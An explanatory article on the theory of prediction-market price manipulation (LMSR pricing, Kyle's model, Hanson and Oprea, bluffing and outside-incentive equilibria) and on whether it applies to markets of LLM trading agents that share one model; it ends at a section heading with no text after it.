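# Manipulating prediction-market prices, and whether the findings carry over to markets of LLM agents that share one model

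## What is a prediction market, and what counts as manipulating its price?

A prediction market is a market in contracts that pay 1 if a stated event happens and 0 if it does not. The event can be almost anything with a checkable answer, such as who wins an election, whether inflation passes 3 percent, or whether a factory opens on time. Because of this payoff, people read a contract's price as a probability, so a price of 0.30 means a 30 percent chance. The Iowa Electronic Markets have offered such contracts on elections since 1988, and some companies, including Hewlett-Packard and Google, have run internal markets to forecast their own business. The public exchanges are now growing fast. *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) attributes most of that doubling, on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket, to sports.

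Once people act on a price, somebody has a reason to distort it. Economists have studied for decades when other traders undo such manipulation. Nearly all of that work is about human traders, who know different things and make different mistakes. AI agents running on one language model largely make the same mistakes, so it is unclear how much of the existing theory and evidence applies to a market with many such agents. A manipulator could trade against those agents or change what all of them read. The agents themselves might also gain from a wrong price.

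### The contract and its price

Under the Iowa rules, each question has two contracts, one that pays 1 if the event happens and one that pays 1 if it does not. A trader can always buy the pair for 1 and sell either contract. One of the two must pay, so the pair is worth 1 and the two prices have to add up to 1. If they added up to 0.95, anyone could buy both and make a sure profit of 0.05.

Suppose the "yes" contract trades at 0.30 and a trader thinks the true chance is 0.40. The trader expects each contract to pay 0.40 on average, so they buy, which raises the price. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.20 sells, which lowers it. An informed trader, who knows something about the outcome that the price does not yet reflect, makes money by moving the price toward the truth. A noise trader, whose orders carry no information about the outcome, moves it at random. Information aggregation is the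 process by which trading brings the price to what the traders' pooled information implies.

How closely the price matches a probability depends on how the traders treat risk. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, work out a case where the match is straightforward. Their traders start from different opinions, receive private signals, learn from the price, and have an appetite for risk that does not change with their wealth. The price then combines all of the private evidence with an average of the starting opinions, weighted toward traders who tolerate more risk.

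The average is taken over odds. Suppose two equally risk-tolerant traders begin at 0.20 and 0.50, or odds of 1 to 4 and 1 to 1. Their combined starting odds are 1 to 2, a probability of one third. If their private signals together favor the event by 3 to 1, the odds become 3 to 2 and the price settles at 0.60. Ottaviani and Sørensen warn that this result holds only under their assumption about risk. They expect some bias in reading the price as a probability when wealth affects how much people bet.

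### Order books and automatic market makers

Prediction markets commonly arrange trades in one of two ways. In an order book, which Kalshi and Polymarket both use, each trader posts an offer to buy or sell a number of contracts at a given price, and the exchange matches compatible offers. The cost of moving the price depends on which offers are waiting. If the book holds 100 contracts for sale at 0.32, another 50 at 0.45 and nothing more below 0.60, a buyer can take all 150 for 54.50, leaving none for sale below 0.60. In a busy market the same price move might cost thousands, and other traders can add or withdraw offers while the buyer is trading.

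An automatic market maker is a program that will trade any amount at any time, at prices set by a fixed formula, so each order executes at once without waiting for another trader. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) uses one in an experiment with language-model traders because this leaves fewer possible causes if the price fails to reach the truth.

The best-known formula of this sort is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. Let y be the number of "yes" shares that the market maker has sold so far and n the number of "no" shares. The LMSR keeps track of a single quantity:

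C(y, n) = b · ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

A trader who buys shares pays the amount by which the purchase raises C, and a trader who sells gets back the amount by which the sale lowers it. The price of a very small purchase of "yes" is the rate at which C rises with y:

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

When equal numbers of "yes" and "no" shares have been sold, p is 0.50. Each additional "yes" share raises p slightly. The operator chooses the constant b, and the larger b is, the more shares it takes to move the price. A larger b also increases the most the operator can lose, so an operator who wants a price that is harder to move has to put up more money. In a market that opens at 0.50, the maximum loss is b · ln 2, or about 69 when b is 100.

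Now take a trader who believes that the chance is q and who cares only about the expected profit of the trade in hand. The expected profit from buying x shares is

q · x − [C(y + x, n) − C(y, n)]

One more share adds q to the trader's expected payoff and costs the current price p. Each purchase raises p, so a trader who starts with p below q maximizes expected profit by buying until p equals q. If p starts above q, the trader sells until it falls to q. Either way, the final price equals the trader's own belief, so a market of such traders always shows the opinion of whoever traded last. This assumes that the trader has enough money to move the price to q, pays no fees, and isn't cautious, since a cautious trader would stop before p reaches q. It also assumes that the trader ignores later trades and anything the price itself might bring about. A trader who takes these into account may have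 a reason to manipulate the price.

### What a false price costs

Let b be 100 and let the price stand at 0.30, which means that traders hold about 85 more "no" shares than "yes" shares. Someone wants it to read 0.60. At that price traders hold about 40 more "yes" shares than "no" shares, so the manipulator has to buy roughly 125 "yes" shares. When only "yes" shares change hands, C works out as n − b · ln(1 − p), and the bill for the whole purchase is therefore

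100 · ln(0.70 / 0.40) ≈ 56

or about 0.45 a share.

If the right probability was 0.30, the 125 shares are worth 0.30 each on average, or about 37.6 in total, and the manipulator's expected loss is about 18.4. There is a 70% chance that the event does not happen and the manipulator loses the whole 56, and a 30% chance that it happens and the manipulator gains about 69.

A second trader, who knows that the chance is 0.30, then pushes the price back by buying about 125 "no" shares for about 69. Each share pays 1 with probability 0.70, so together they are worth about 87.7, and the trader's expected gain is 18.4, exactly the manipulator's expected loss. The market maker has now sold 125 "yes" shares and 125 "no" shares and has collected enough money to pay whichever side wins, so the manipulator has in effect paid the second trader. Some economists argue that manipulators make prices more accurate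 by offering this reward.

The manipulator's expected loss is the same whether or not anyone corrects the price, but a correction limits how long the false price lasts. If another trader corrects it within a minute, the manipulator has spent 18.4 to hold the price at 0.60 for that minute and has to spend it again to restore the false price. If nobody corrects it, the same 18.4 keeps the price at 0.60 until the contract settles.

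Small pushes are disproportionately cheap. Moving the price halfway, from 0.30 to 0.45, has an expected cost of 4.7, about a quarter of the cost of moving it all the way to 0.60. The expected cost is also proportional to b, so the full push costs 184 when b is 1,000. Whether the push is worth its cost depends on how much the manipulator gains elsewhere from a false price of 0.60.

### Four acts that go by the name of manipulation

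Price manipulation here means trading or spreading information to move the price away from what the manipulator believes is right, for gain now or later. A rich, badly misinformed trader who buys a contract up to 0.60 has the same effect on the price as the manipulator above, but isn't manipulating it, because the trader sincerely believes the contract is worth that much. It can be impossible to tell the two apart from the trading record alone.

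The clearest motive for manipulation is an outside incentive, a gain that depends on the market's price or on decisions based on it, rather than on the contract's payoff. For example, a campaign's backer might buy the candidate's contract so that donors think the candidate can win. A manager might buy contracts in the company's internal market that pay if a project finishes on time, so that the project keeps its budget. Such traders expect to lose money in the market and treat the loss as an expense. Ottaviani and Sørensen use the term "price manipulation" only for this case, where traders want to affect decisions that others base on the price.

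A trader with no stake outside the market can also mislead others in order to profit later within it. Someone with good private news first sells, so that the others think the news is bad and the price drops, and then buys a larger amount at the lower price. The trader accepts a loss on the first trade to make a larger gain later, which works only if the others take that trade as honest. Spreading a false rumor can have the same effect and costs less than a misleading trade.

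Changing the outcome is different from manipulating the price. A bettor might pay a player to lose, or tamper with the instrument whose reading settles the contract, and the price could still accurately forecast the rigged event. Ottaviani and Sørensen model this inside a firm whose employees both trade on a project and work on it. Employees who hold more "yes" than "no" contracts have a reason to help the project, and those who hold more "no" contracts have a reason to hinder it. These opposing efforts waste resources and generally cancel only in part. If two traders are equally cautious, the one whose estimate of the project's chance of success is closer to one half pushes harder, because the same effort changes a middling probability more than an extreme one. The net effect is to help projects priced below 0.50 and harm those priced above it.

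Finally, one person can fake volume by trading with themselves through two accounts to make a market look busy. With an LMSR market maker and no fees, buying 100 shares and immediately selling them back costs nothing and leaves the price unchanged, but adds 200 shares to the recorded volume. The harm is indirect, since the fake activity may lead readers to trust the price more.

These categories overlap. Ottaviani and Sørensen point to work by Goldstein and Guembel on the stock market, in which a speculator sells a company's shares, the falling price leads the company to invest badly, the shares really do lose value, and the speculator buys them back for less. The speculator misleads others for later profit, and succeeds by changing the outcome. What follows is mainly about outside incentives and misleading others for later profit, because both depend on how the other traders form their beliefs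 and respond to a price, which changes when those traders are AI agents.

### LLM agents and copies

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An LLM agent is a program that sends information to such a model and carries out the decision the model returns. The trading agent that Wang and Saxena (2026) built for *Fake News, Real Crashes* has only 130 lines of code around one call to GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive OpenAI model. Each trading day, the agent sends the model recent prices, trading volumes, and a bundle of news and social-media text. The model returns a decision to buy, sell or hold, a quantity, and two prices at which to close the position.

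Copies are agents that run on the same underlying language model, whatever their prompts, budgets or data. They can have unconnected owners and different brand names. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes an AI forecaster as a leading general model plus a scaffold, the surrounding software that searches for evidence and organizes the model's work. Two rival forecasting products may well run on the same model.

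But copies of a model can give different answers, partly because of sampling. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely words. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely word, and Wang and Saxena treat their agent's decision at that setting as fixed. At higher temperatures the same question can get an answer of 0.35 on one run and 0.42 on the next.

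Agents can also differ in their prompts. An owner can instruct an agent to be cautious, to look for reasons why the consensus is wrong, or to follow trends. Copies of the same model can also hold different data. In eight of the twelve teams that Galanis assembled, all three traders ran on the same model, but each received a private signal about the answer and so had its own reason to buy or sell.

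Some of these differences are more useful to a market than others. Data that only one copy holds is information that trading can bring into the price. Random variation from sampling adds no information, and averaging a hundred runs of one model on one question removes it, leaving the model's own opinion, right or wrong. Differences in prompts fall in between, because a prompt may change which considerations the model weighs but cannot supply facts that the model lacks. The measure that matters is error correlation, the degree to which two forecasters tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. Researchers have measured it for language models and found it to be well above zero.

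The news in many markets is also public, so copies of a model often share their data as well. Wang and Saxena describe thousands of agents that read the same feed and follow nearly identical policies. One post can then change many portfolios at once.

### Where AI forecasters and traders stand in 2026

This matters because AI systems now forecast well, which they did not do until recently. On the website Metaculus, people and programs state probabilities for future events and are scored for accuracy. In September 2026, an AI won the site's seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) had counted five AI agents in the top ten a few weeks before the tournament ended. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting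 company, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won the summer 2026 round by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the gap was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still placed above every bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

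Other comparisons reach similar conclusions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records, on the institute's own benchmark. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) attributes the top results mostly to specialized systems but estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. A trader no longer needs unusual skill to get a good forecast, and many traders are likely to get theirs from the same few models.

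Some brokers now let customers trade through AI agents. Robinhood, one of the largest American trading platforms for private investors, announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own agents to their accounts, according to Galanis. Wang and Saxena report that Interactive Brokers and Public.com followed. Both sources mostly describe share trading, so they show that agents can be connected to brokerage accounts but offer little evidence about prediction markets.

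A search found no reliable figure for how much of the trading on Polymarket or Kalshi comes from AI agents. The closest figure is from the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026), which examined 12,355 Polymarket wallets that had bet on unlikely outcomes and classed 760 of them, about 6 percent, as bots. This is a share of wallets, not of money traded. It leaves out wallets that didn't bet on longshots, and the bots may include simple scripts that don't use a language model.

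## Why might other traders cancel out a manipulator?

In the earlier example of a false price, a second trader who knew the right probability pushed the price back to 0.30 and collected what the manipulator expected to lose. Traders will do this only if learning the right probability is profitable. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, calculated that profit, which depends on how much other people trade for reasons unrelated to the facts. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, added a manipulator to a similar market and showed that this can make the price more accurate. Their theorem requires conditions that only some markets meet.

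### Kyle's market

Kyle's simplest model has one round of trading. The informed trader knows what the asset is worth but submits an order at the same time as the noise traders, without seeing theirs. Market makers then see only the total of all the orders and set a single price at which they fill them. Competition forces them to set that price at their best estimate of the asset's value given the total, so they break even on average. An LMSR market maker, by contrast, follows its formula regardless of who is trading.

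The asset's value, v, has average p₀ and variance Σ, and the noise traders' net order has average zero and standard deviation σ_u. Kyle assumes that both are normally distributed. For a contract that pays 1 or 0, whose payoff isn't normally distributed, v can stand for the probability that the informed trader gives the event, as long as that probability stays well away from 0 and 1.

Suppose that the market makers raise the price by λ for each contract of net buying. This λ is the price-impact coefficient. The noise orders average zero, so an informed trader who buys x contracts expects to pay p₀ + λx for each and to make a profit of

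(v − p₀ − λx) · x

Every extra contract raises the price of the whole order, so the trader has a reason to limit its size. Profit is highest at x = (v − p₀) / (2λ), which on average moves the price halfway from p₀ to v.

The market makers know that the informed trader reasons like this. Write β for 1/(2λ), the number of contracts the trader buys per unit of mispricing. The best estimate of v then rises with each contract of net buying by

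λ = βΣ / (β²Σ + σ_u²)

The denominator is the variance of the total order, and the numerator measures how closely the total moves with v. Only one positive λ satisfies both equations:

λ = ½ · √Σ / σ_u

With this λ, the informed trader's expected profit, averaged over all the values that v might take, is

½ · σ_u · √Σ

If p₀ = 0.50, √Σ = 0.10 and σ_u = 100 contracts, then λ is 0.0005, so net buying of 100 contracts raises the price by 0.05. A trader who learns that v is 0.60 buys 100 contracts at an expected price of 0.55 and expects to make 5. The trader's average profit over all values of v is also 5, and the noise traders lose 5 on average.

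If σ_u doubles to 200, λ halves to 0.00025. The same trader now buys 200 contracts, still at an expected price of 0.55, and expects to make 10. Kyle describes noise trading as camouflage because more of it lets the informed trader buy more before the market makers notice.

The extra noise does not make the price less accurate. With either amount of noise, trading removes exactly half of the variance in v, so the typical error (the standard deviation of v around the price) falls from 0.10 to about 0.071. When the noise doubles, the informed trader trades twice as much, so the total order predicts v as well as before. Kyle found the same pattern when trading continues over many rounds. By the end, the price reflects everything the informed trader knows, and doubling the noise still doubles the informed trader's profit without affecting prices.

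### A trader with a target price

Hanson and Oprea's manipulator wants to make a trading profit, but also wants the price to be close to a private target, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between them. The other traders don't know the target, but they know what it is on average. An early version, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), also assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected profit.

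A simplified version of the argument needs only Kyle's market and one manipulator, who knows nothing special about v and tries to maximize

trading profit − w · (p − T)²

Here p is the price, T is the target, and w measures how much the manipulator cares about hitting it. Let T̄ be the average target that the market makers expect. They can work out what order a manipulator with that target would place, and they react only when the total order differs from it. The manipulator's best order is then

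m = 2w(T̄ − p₀) + w(T − T̄) / (1 + wλ)

The market makers expect the first part and discount it, so it doesn't move the price. The second part depends on how far this manipulator's target lies from the average. Nobody can predict this part, and it moves the price as a noise trader's order would.

Suppose the manipulators are a candidate's backers. Their average target is 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.16, and w is 1,500, so a price 0.10 away from the target is as bad for a backer as losing 15. Ordinary noise still has a standard deviation of 100 contracts. A backer with a target of 0.60 buys 300 contracts, and the price stays at 0.50 on average. Buying nothing would be worse for the backer, because market makers who expect 300 purchases and see none would suspect informed selling and lower the price to about 0.43.

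A more ambitious backer, with a target of 0.76, buys about 475 contracts and lifts the price to about 0.54. One with a target of 0.44 buys only about 125, and the price falls to about 0.46 even though the backer is buying. Over all backers the price averages 0.50, as it would without them, so the average target has no effect.

The unpredictable part of a backer's order has a standard deviation of about 175 contracts. Adding the ordinary noise brings the total to √(100² + 175²), or about 200. The manipulator's arrival therefore helps the informed trader as much as doubling the noise would, raising the expected profit from 5 to 10. About 7.5 of that comes from the manipulator. The ordinary noise traders now lose about 2.5, half as much as before, because each contract moves the price half as far.

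### Where the extra accuracy comes from

None of this alone makes the price more accurate. With a fixed amount of information, the price in Kyle's model has a typical error of 0.071 whether the noise is 100 or 200, and whether it comes from gamblers or a campaign. A manipulator improves the price only if the larger profit leads someone to learn something that nobody in the market would otherwise have known.

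Suppose that anyone can learn v by paying for a private poll, and that the market makers can tell whether someone has commissioned one. The poll is worth 5 to a trader if there is no manipulator and 10 if there is one. The manipulator's effect on the typical error then depends on what the poll costs.

| Cost of the poll | Typical error without the manipulator | Typical error with the manipulator |
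|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 8 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| 12 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The manipulator causes someone to commission the poll only if it costs between 5 and 10. At a cost of 3, somebody would commission it anyway, and at 12 nobody would, even with the manipulator. If polls of different quality were available at different prices, the improvement would be more gradual, but it would still have to come from the research.

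Hanson describes both responses in his chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's collection *Information Markets* (2006). Traders who expect more noise bet more heavily on what they already know, which at best keeps accuracy the same. They also put more effort into gathering information, which raises accuracy. Hanson supports this by noting that markets with more noise trading and higher volume tend to be more accurate, other things being equal. That is weak evidence for the mechanism, since people may know more about questions that attract a lot of betting.

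### One manipulation and the prospect of many

A backer can lift the price to 0.54, yet backers make the price more accurate. Hanson addressed this apparent contradiction in a blog post, *Rah Price Manipulators*, after the writer Matthew Yglesias objected that coal and oil interests could afford to lose money in a climate prediction market if the false price weakened support for clean-energy laws. Hanson answered that "manipulation works" can mean two things.

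Hanson grants that a manipulator who buys more raises the price ex post, with everyone else's behavior held constant, provided that the other traders think the buyer may know something and can't tell how eager the buyer is to manipulate. But the possibility of manipulation leads the others to trade more and learn more, in the hope of winning the manipulator's money. This makes the price more accurate ex ante, averaged over everything a manipulator might want and everything anyone might know.

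In the example with a poll that costs 8, the backer with a target of 0.76 adds about 0.04 to the price. But the prospect of such backers also made the poll worth buying, and without the poll the typical error would have been 0.10 instead of 0.071.

A reader of the post asked how an insider with genuine data could move the price from 65 to 64 percent if a manipulator could not move it to 66. The reply pointed back to the distinction between ex post and ex ante. In Kyle's model, both traders can move the price. Market makers see only the total of all orders, so an unexpected order for 100 contracts has the same effect whoever sent it. If market makers ignored surprising orders, they would be safe from manipulators, but the price would also stop responding to information.

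The theorem applies to the average accuracy of prices over many markets, or over many possible manipulators in one market. Someone deciding whether to fund a stadium sees only one price, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that this price is close to the truth.

### What the result needs

Other traders cancel out a manipulator only if they are right, on average, about the manipulator's aims. Suppose the market makers wrongly put the backers' average target at 0.50. The backer who wants 0.60 then needs only about 109 contracts to raise the price to about 0.53. The same misjudgment helps every backer, so the errors no longer average out and the price is biased.

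Defenders can answer that being right on average is a modest requirement, since traders don't have to identify the manipulator, a task that Giberson, in *Deep-pocketed Manipulators Are a Prediction Market's Friend*, also considers very hard. If contracts on one party's candidates keep turning out to be overpriced, traders can profit by selling them without knowing who has been buying. This is a good answer for elections, which are held regularly, but a much weaker one for the first market on a new question, where traders have no record to learn from.

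Capital is a harder problem. In the simplified model, the order that everyone expects from the manipulator grows in proportion to w. If the backers care ten times as much about the price, the average backer buys 3,000 contracts, and the market makers have to sell all of them at 0.50 without flinching. Real market makers would want to be paid for the risk. Wolfers and Zitzewitz, in their own chapter of Hahn and Tetlock, adapt Kyle's market to a contract that pays 1 or 0 and make the market makers risk-averse. Leaving out transaction costs, the price becomes

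p = q + p(1 − p) · X / W

where q is the right probability, which the market makers know, X is the number of contracts they have to sell on balance, and W is their wealth. If q is 0.50 and X is 3,000, market makers with 100,000 between them set the price at about 0.51. With only 10,000, they set it at about 0.57. They aren't fooled in either case, but they can't afford to keep the price at 0.50. Risk aversion on the informed trader's side does damage as well. Kyle notes that extra noise would no longer leave accuracy unchanged if the informed trader were cautious, since a cautious trader wouldn't scale up the order in full.

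Hanson accepts the condition but thinks most prediction markets can meet it, either with a few traders who have a lot of money or with many who have a little. This is because the sums are usually small relative to the world's capital, and the risks are rarely economy-wide ones that nobody can diversify away. The blog post *Prediction market manipulation* (2010) adds that a manipulator "just rents" the false price and has to keep paying for it. Siemroth's economic model gives another reason for optimism. Traders with more money to bet have more reason to pay for information, because they can use it on more contracts, so they tend to be both better informed and more influential.

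However, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) find in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* that large biased traders can temporarily shift the price, in proportion to their share of the market's capital. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) report laboratory markets in which well-funded, single-minded manipulators made the price useless as a forecast. These findings are compatible with Hanson's argument, which assumes that the rest of the market can outspend the manipulator. That depends partly on the market's rules. The Iowa Electronic Markets cap positions at $500, which restrains manipulators but also prevents any single trader from offsetting several of them.

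The third requirement is that better information exists and that traders can get it affordably. Wolfers and Zitzewitz doubt that this always holds inside companies. A firm may keep outsiders out of its internal market to protect its secrets, and research may be so expensive that the remaining traders can't offset a manipulator. They also imagine a market where the firms in an industry trade on which technical standard it should adopt. Every firm has a stake in the answer, so trades would mostly reflect what each one wants, and the market would become an auction if positions were unlimited or a vote if they were limited.

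Kyle's model offers a partial defense, because when nobody can learn more, extra noise leaves the price as accurate as before, as long as traders have the capital to scale up their bets. The market's operator can also subsidize trading until research pays. A subsidy doesn't help with the industry standard, though, because the size of the reward isn't the problem if hardly anyone trades on information.

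Finally, the informed traders must not all make the same mistake. Kyle's informed trader sees v without error, whereas a real trader sees a poll, a news report or a model's forecast. If everyone relies on the same misleading poll, larger profits only lead more people to read it and to bet more on what it shows. Their bets then help the manipulator instead of correcting the price. Smart and colleagues find that a false price lasts longer when the other bettors follow the crowd and learn slowly.

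Defenders can reply that Hanson and Oprea's early version already allows for irrational traders. Siemroth also argues that a market can forecast well even when its traders hold systematically biased opinions, because the prospect of profit leads them to gather information and the best informed bet the most. A single trader who isn't fooled can be enough, since Kyle's market has only one informed trader. But that trader must find information the others lack and have enough money to bet against them all at once, so this answer depends on the conditions about information and capital. It is least convincing when all the traders draw on one source, as copies of a single model might.

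### "Accuracy isn't everything"

Even where all the conditions hold, a more accurate price may not be more useful. This point came up in 2007, after the price of Hillary Clinton's contract on the exchange Intrade had risen suspiciously. In a column that Giberson quotes, the economist Tim Harford summed up Hanson and Oprea's case by saying that manipulators are "paying other traders to pay attention." Giberson agreed that manipulators help a market in the longer run. Eric Zitzewitz wrote a post in response. In its title, as Giberson records it, he asked whether manipulation is good for a prediction market and answered, "Accuracy Isn't Everything."

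Hanson's chapter describes how manipulators could do harm even if they make prices more accurate on average, because the harm from a wrong price may depend on more than the size of the error. For example, a market might be off by 0.10 on each of ten questions without manipulators, but by 0.05 on nine and 0.30 on the tenth with them. The average error drops from 0.10 to 0.075, but if only the tenth question is important, the market's users are worse off. Hanson's example is a market on terrorist attacks. Terrorists might arrange for the largest attacks to coincide with the largest forecasting errors, so that the market got better at predicting attacks in general but missed the big ones more often. He proposes having the market estimate the quantity that matters for the decision, which in this case is how much harm an attack would do, not just whether one occurs.

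Giberson conceded that, because manipulation is possible, every price carries an implied warning that it may not reflect what traders really think. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* describes an experiment in which people acting as managers used a market price to help choose policies. When manipulators were present, the managers underused the information in the price. Suspicion of manipulation also led them to choose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating.

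Hanson would compare prediction markets with the alternatives. Interested parties also lobby expert committees and slant the reports of supposedly independent agencies, so the possibility of manipulation isn't in itself a reason to prefer committees or agencies. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to abolish prediction markets, but it doesn't make managers use an accurate price that they distrust. *Prediction market manipulation* argues that no even moderately sophisticated reader takes a sudden jump on a few trades as proof that the facts have changed. The post recalls that bloggers alleged manipulation within hours of one such jump on Intrade. But readers who ignore sudden jumps will also ignore the ones that informed traders cause.

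## When does an informed trader gain by misleading the market?

A trader who trades only once with an LMSR market maker does best by trading honestly. One who can trade again later may do better by bluffing, which means pushing the price the wrong way and then profiting from the correction, or by withholding, which means leaving the price alone until others have traded. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) shows that whether these tactics pay depends on how the traders' private signals relate to each other.

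### A bluff with two coins

In their simplest example, Alice and Bob each toss a coin and see only their own result. The contract pays 1 if both coins come up heads. Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. Suppose the coins are fair, the opening price is 0.25 and b is 100.

Suppose both trade honestly. If Alice has tails, she knows the contract is worthless and sells until the price is almost 0, which earns her 28.8. If she has heads, she raises the price to 0.50. Bob then moves it to 1 if he has heads and to 0 if he has tails, and Alice has no reason to trade again.

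Now suppose Alice has tails but raises the price to 0.50. The contract will pay nothing, so this costs her 40.5. If Bob has tails too, he sells down to 0 and she never gets the money back. If he has heads and trusts her, he pushes the price toward 1. Even if he stopped at 0.99, selling back down to 0 would earn her 460. Honest trading therefore can't be an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy.

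Bob can work this out as well, so with heads he stops short of 1. Chen and colleagues find the balance for a version in which Alice, when she has tails, must either trade honestly or bluff in exactly this way. She bluffs one time in three. A price of 0.50 then means that she has heads with probability 0.75, and Bob, if he has heads, moves the price to 0.75 and no further. Alice's two options with tails now pay the same. Honest trading earns 28.8. A bluff costs 40.5, and in the half of cases where Bob has heads it earns 138.6 when she sells from 0.75 down to 0:

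−40.5 + ½ · 138.6 ≈ 28.8

Alice doesn't fool Bob on average. When he leaves the price at 0.75, both coins are heads three times in four. But that price is less informative than it would be with honest traders, who would have brought it to 0 or 1 by then. The price becomes fully accurate only with Alice's last trade, when she no longer has a reason to lie.

The possibility of bluffing also moves profit from Bob to Alice. Her average profit rises from 21.6 under honest trading to 28.8, and his falls from 34.7 to 27.5. Her whole gain comes from the times when she has heads and isn't bluffing. Because Bob suspects a bluff, he leaves the price at 0.75, and she can then buy until it reaches 1.

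### Why the relation between the signals matters

With an LMSR market maker, the profits of successive trades add up to the profit of a single trade that moves the price from its opening value to its final one. Alice's last trade always brings the price to what both signals together imply. The total that she and Bob can expect to earn is therefore fixed, so she maximizes her expected profit by minimizing his.

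In the coin game, Alice leaves Bob the least to earn by revealing nothing. The coins are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other, but Bob can make much better use of his coin once he knows hers. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever the signals are independent and Bob knows Alice's strategy, he earns least if she leaves the price unchanged. They also consider a game in which each trader trades once and Alice chooses who goes first. She lets Bob go first, because the second trader expects to earn 34.7 and the first only 21.6.

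Many private signals are correlated, unlike coin flips. Chen and colleagues describe a batch of products made from either good or poor materials. A product breaks in its first month with probability 0.01 if the materials are good and 0.10 if they are poor, and each customer knows only whether their own product broke. The signals are conditionally independent, meaning that they are independent once the quality of the materials is fixed. While the quality is unknown, they are correlated, because one broken product makes it more likely that others will break.

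Such an overlap favors whoever trades first. Say an event has a starting chance of 0.50, and Alice and Bob each receive a tip that is right 80 percent of the time, with unrelated errors. With b at 100, if both trade honestly, the first trader expects to earn 19.3 and the second 12.6, because the first tip is already in the price and the second adds less to it. Suppose Alice trades first and her tip favors the event. If she pushes the price down to 0.20 instead of up to 0.80, she expects to lose 7.9 overall, even if Bob believes her completely and she trades again after him.

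Chen and colleagues prove that when signals are conditionally independent, honest trading at the first opportunity is the only equilibrium, for any finite number of traders and rounds. When signals are independent, honest trading is not an equilibrium if anyone trades more than once, as long as each trader's signal always adds something to what the others know. If the market has no fixed last round, no equilibrium reveals all the traders' information after a finite number of trades, because a trader about to reveal their last piece of information would do better to bluff and trade again later.

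One proposed remedy is to shrink the gains and losses on later trades by a constant factor per round. This makes bluffing less profitable, because a bluffer takes the loss early and the profit late. Under this rule, in a two-trader market with independent signals, the expected distance between the price and the full-information price shrinks exponentially. The drawback is that traders also earn less from news that arrives late.

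Which case applies depends on the question. If the fact is already settled and traders hold separate clues to it, their signals may be close to conditionally independent. If each trader knows one ingredient of the outcome, as voters know their own votes, the signals are more like the coins. These theorems don't cover the many real questions that fit neither description.

### A trader who gains from a high final price

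So far, Alice has aimed only to make money in the market. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, first version 2011) gives her an incentive outside it. In the paper's motivating example, a health agency uses a prediction market on the severity of the coming flu season to decide how much vaccine to buy. Alice is a vaccine maker, so she gains if the final price is high, and everyone knows this. She trades once and then Bob trades once, so she cannot bluff to profit from a later trade.

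In their first numerical example, Alice puts the chance of a severe season at 0.64 if her private news is good for her (it points to a severe season) and at 0.54 if it is bad. Bob's signal matters far more, as the chance given both signals shows:

| | Bob's signal points to a severe season | Bob's signal points to a mild one |
|---|---|---|
| Alice has good news | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Alice has bad news | 0.90 | 0.00 |

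If Bob thinks that Alice has good news, the final price is 0.10 higher, whatever his own signal is. Suppose b is 100 and Alice's outside payoff is 100 times the final price. Convincing Bob that she has good news then raises that payoff by 10.

Her expected cost of moving the price to r when she believes f, compared with moving it honestly to f, is

L(f, r) = b · [f · ln(f/r) + (1 − f) · ln((1 − f)/(1 − r))]

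When Alice has bad news, she loses only 2.1 by moving the price to 0.64 instead of 0.54. If Bob took 0.64 as proof of good news, she would always accept that loss to gain 10. Bob therefore doesn't take it as proof, and when Alice does have good news, she has to convince him by doing something she wouldn't do with bad news.

Alice can show Bob that her news is good by overshooting. If her news were bad, moving the price to 0.747 would cost her the full 10, so she would gain nothing. With good news, the same move costs her 2.8. Bob can therefore take a price of 0.747 as proof of good news. He combines it with his own signal and moves the price to 1.00 or 0.10, where it would have ended if Alice had no stake.

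The final price fully reflects Alice's information, and her stake earns her nothing extra. It just means she has to spend 2.8 whenever she has good news, and that money goes to Bob. Chen, Gao and colleagues compare this with the economist Michael Spence's model of the job market, in which able workers get an education because less able workers would not find it worthwhile to do the same.

This works if Alice is willing to go at least as far with good news as with bad. Write Y_H for the highest price to which she would go with good news if that convinced Bob, and Y_T for the highest with bad news. Each is the price at which L equals her expected outside gain. An equilibrium in which her information fully reaches the price exists if and only if

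Y_H ≥ Y_T

In the example, Y_H is 0.827 and Y_T is 0.747. The condition always holds when the two traders' signals are independent. Alice then stands to gain the same amount whichever signal she has, and she loses less by setting a high price when she really believes the chance is high. Independent signals help here, although they encourage bluffing for profit within the market.

### When the information is lost

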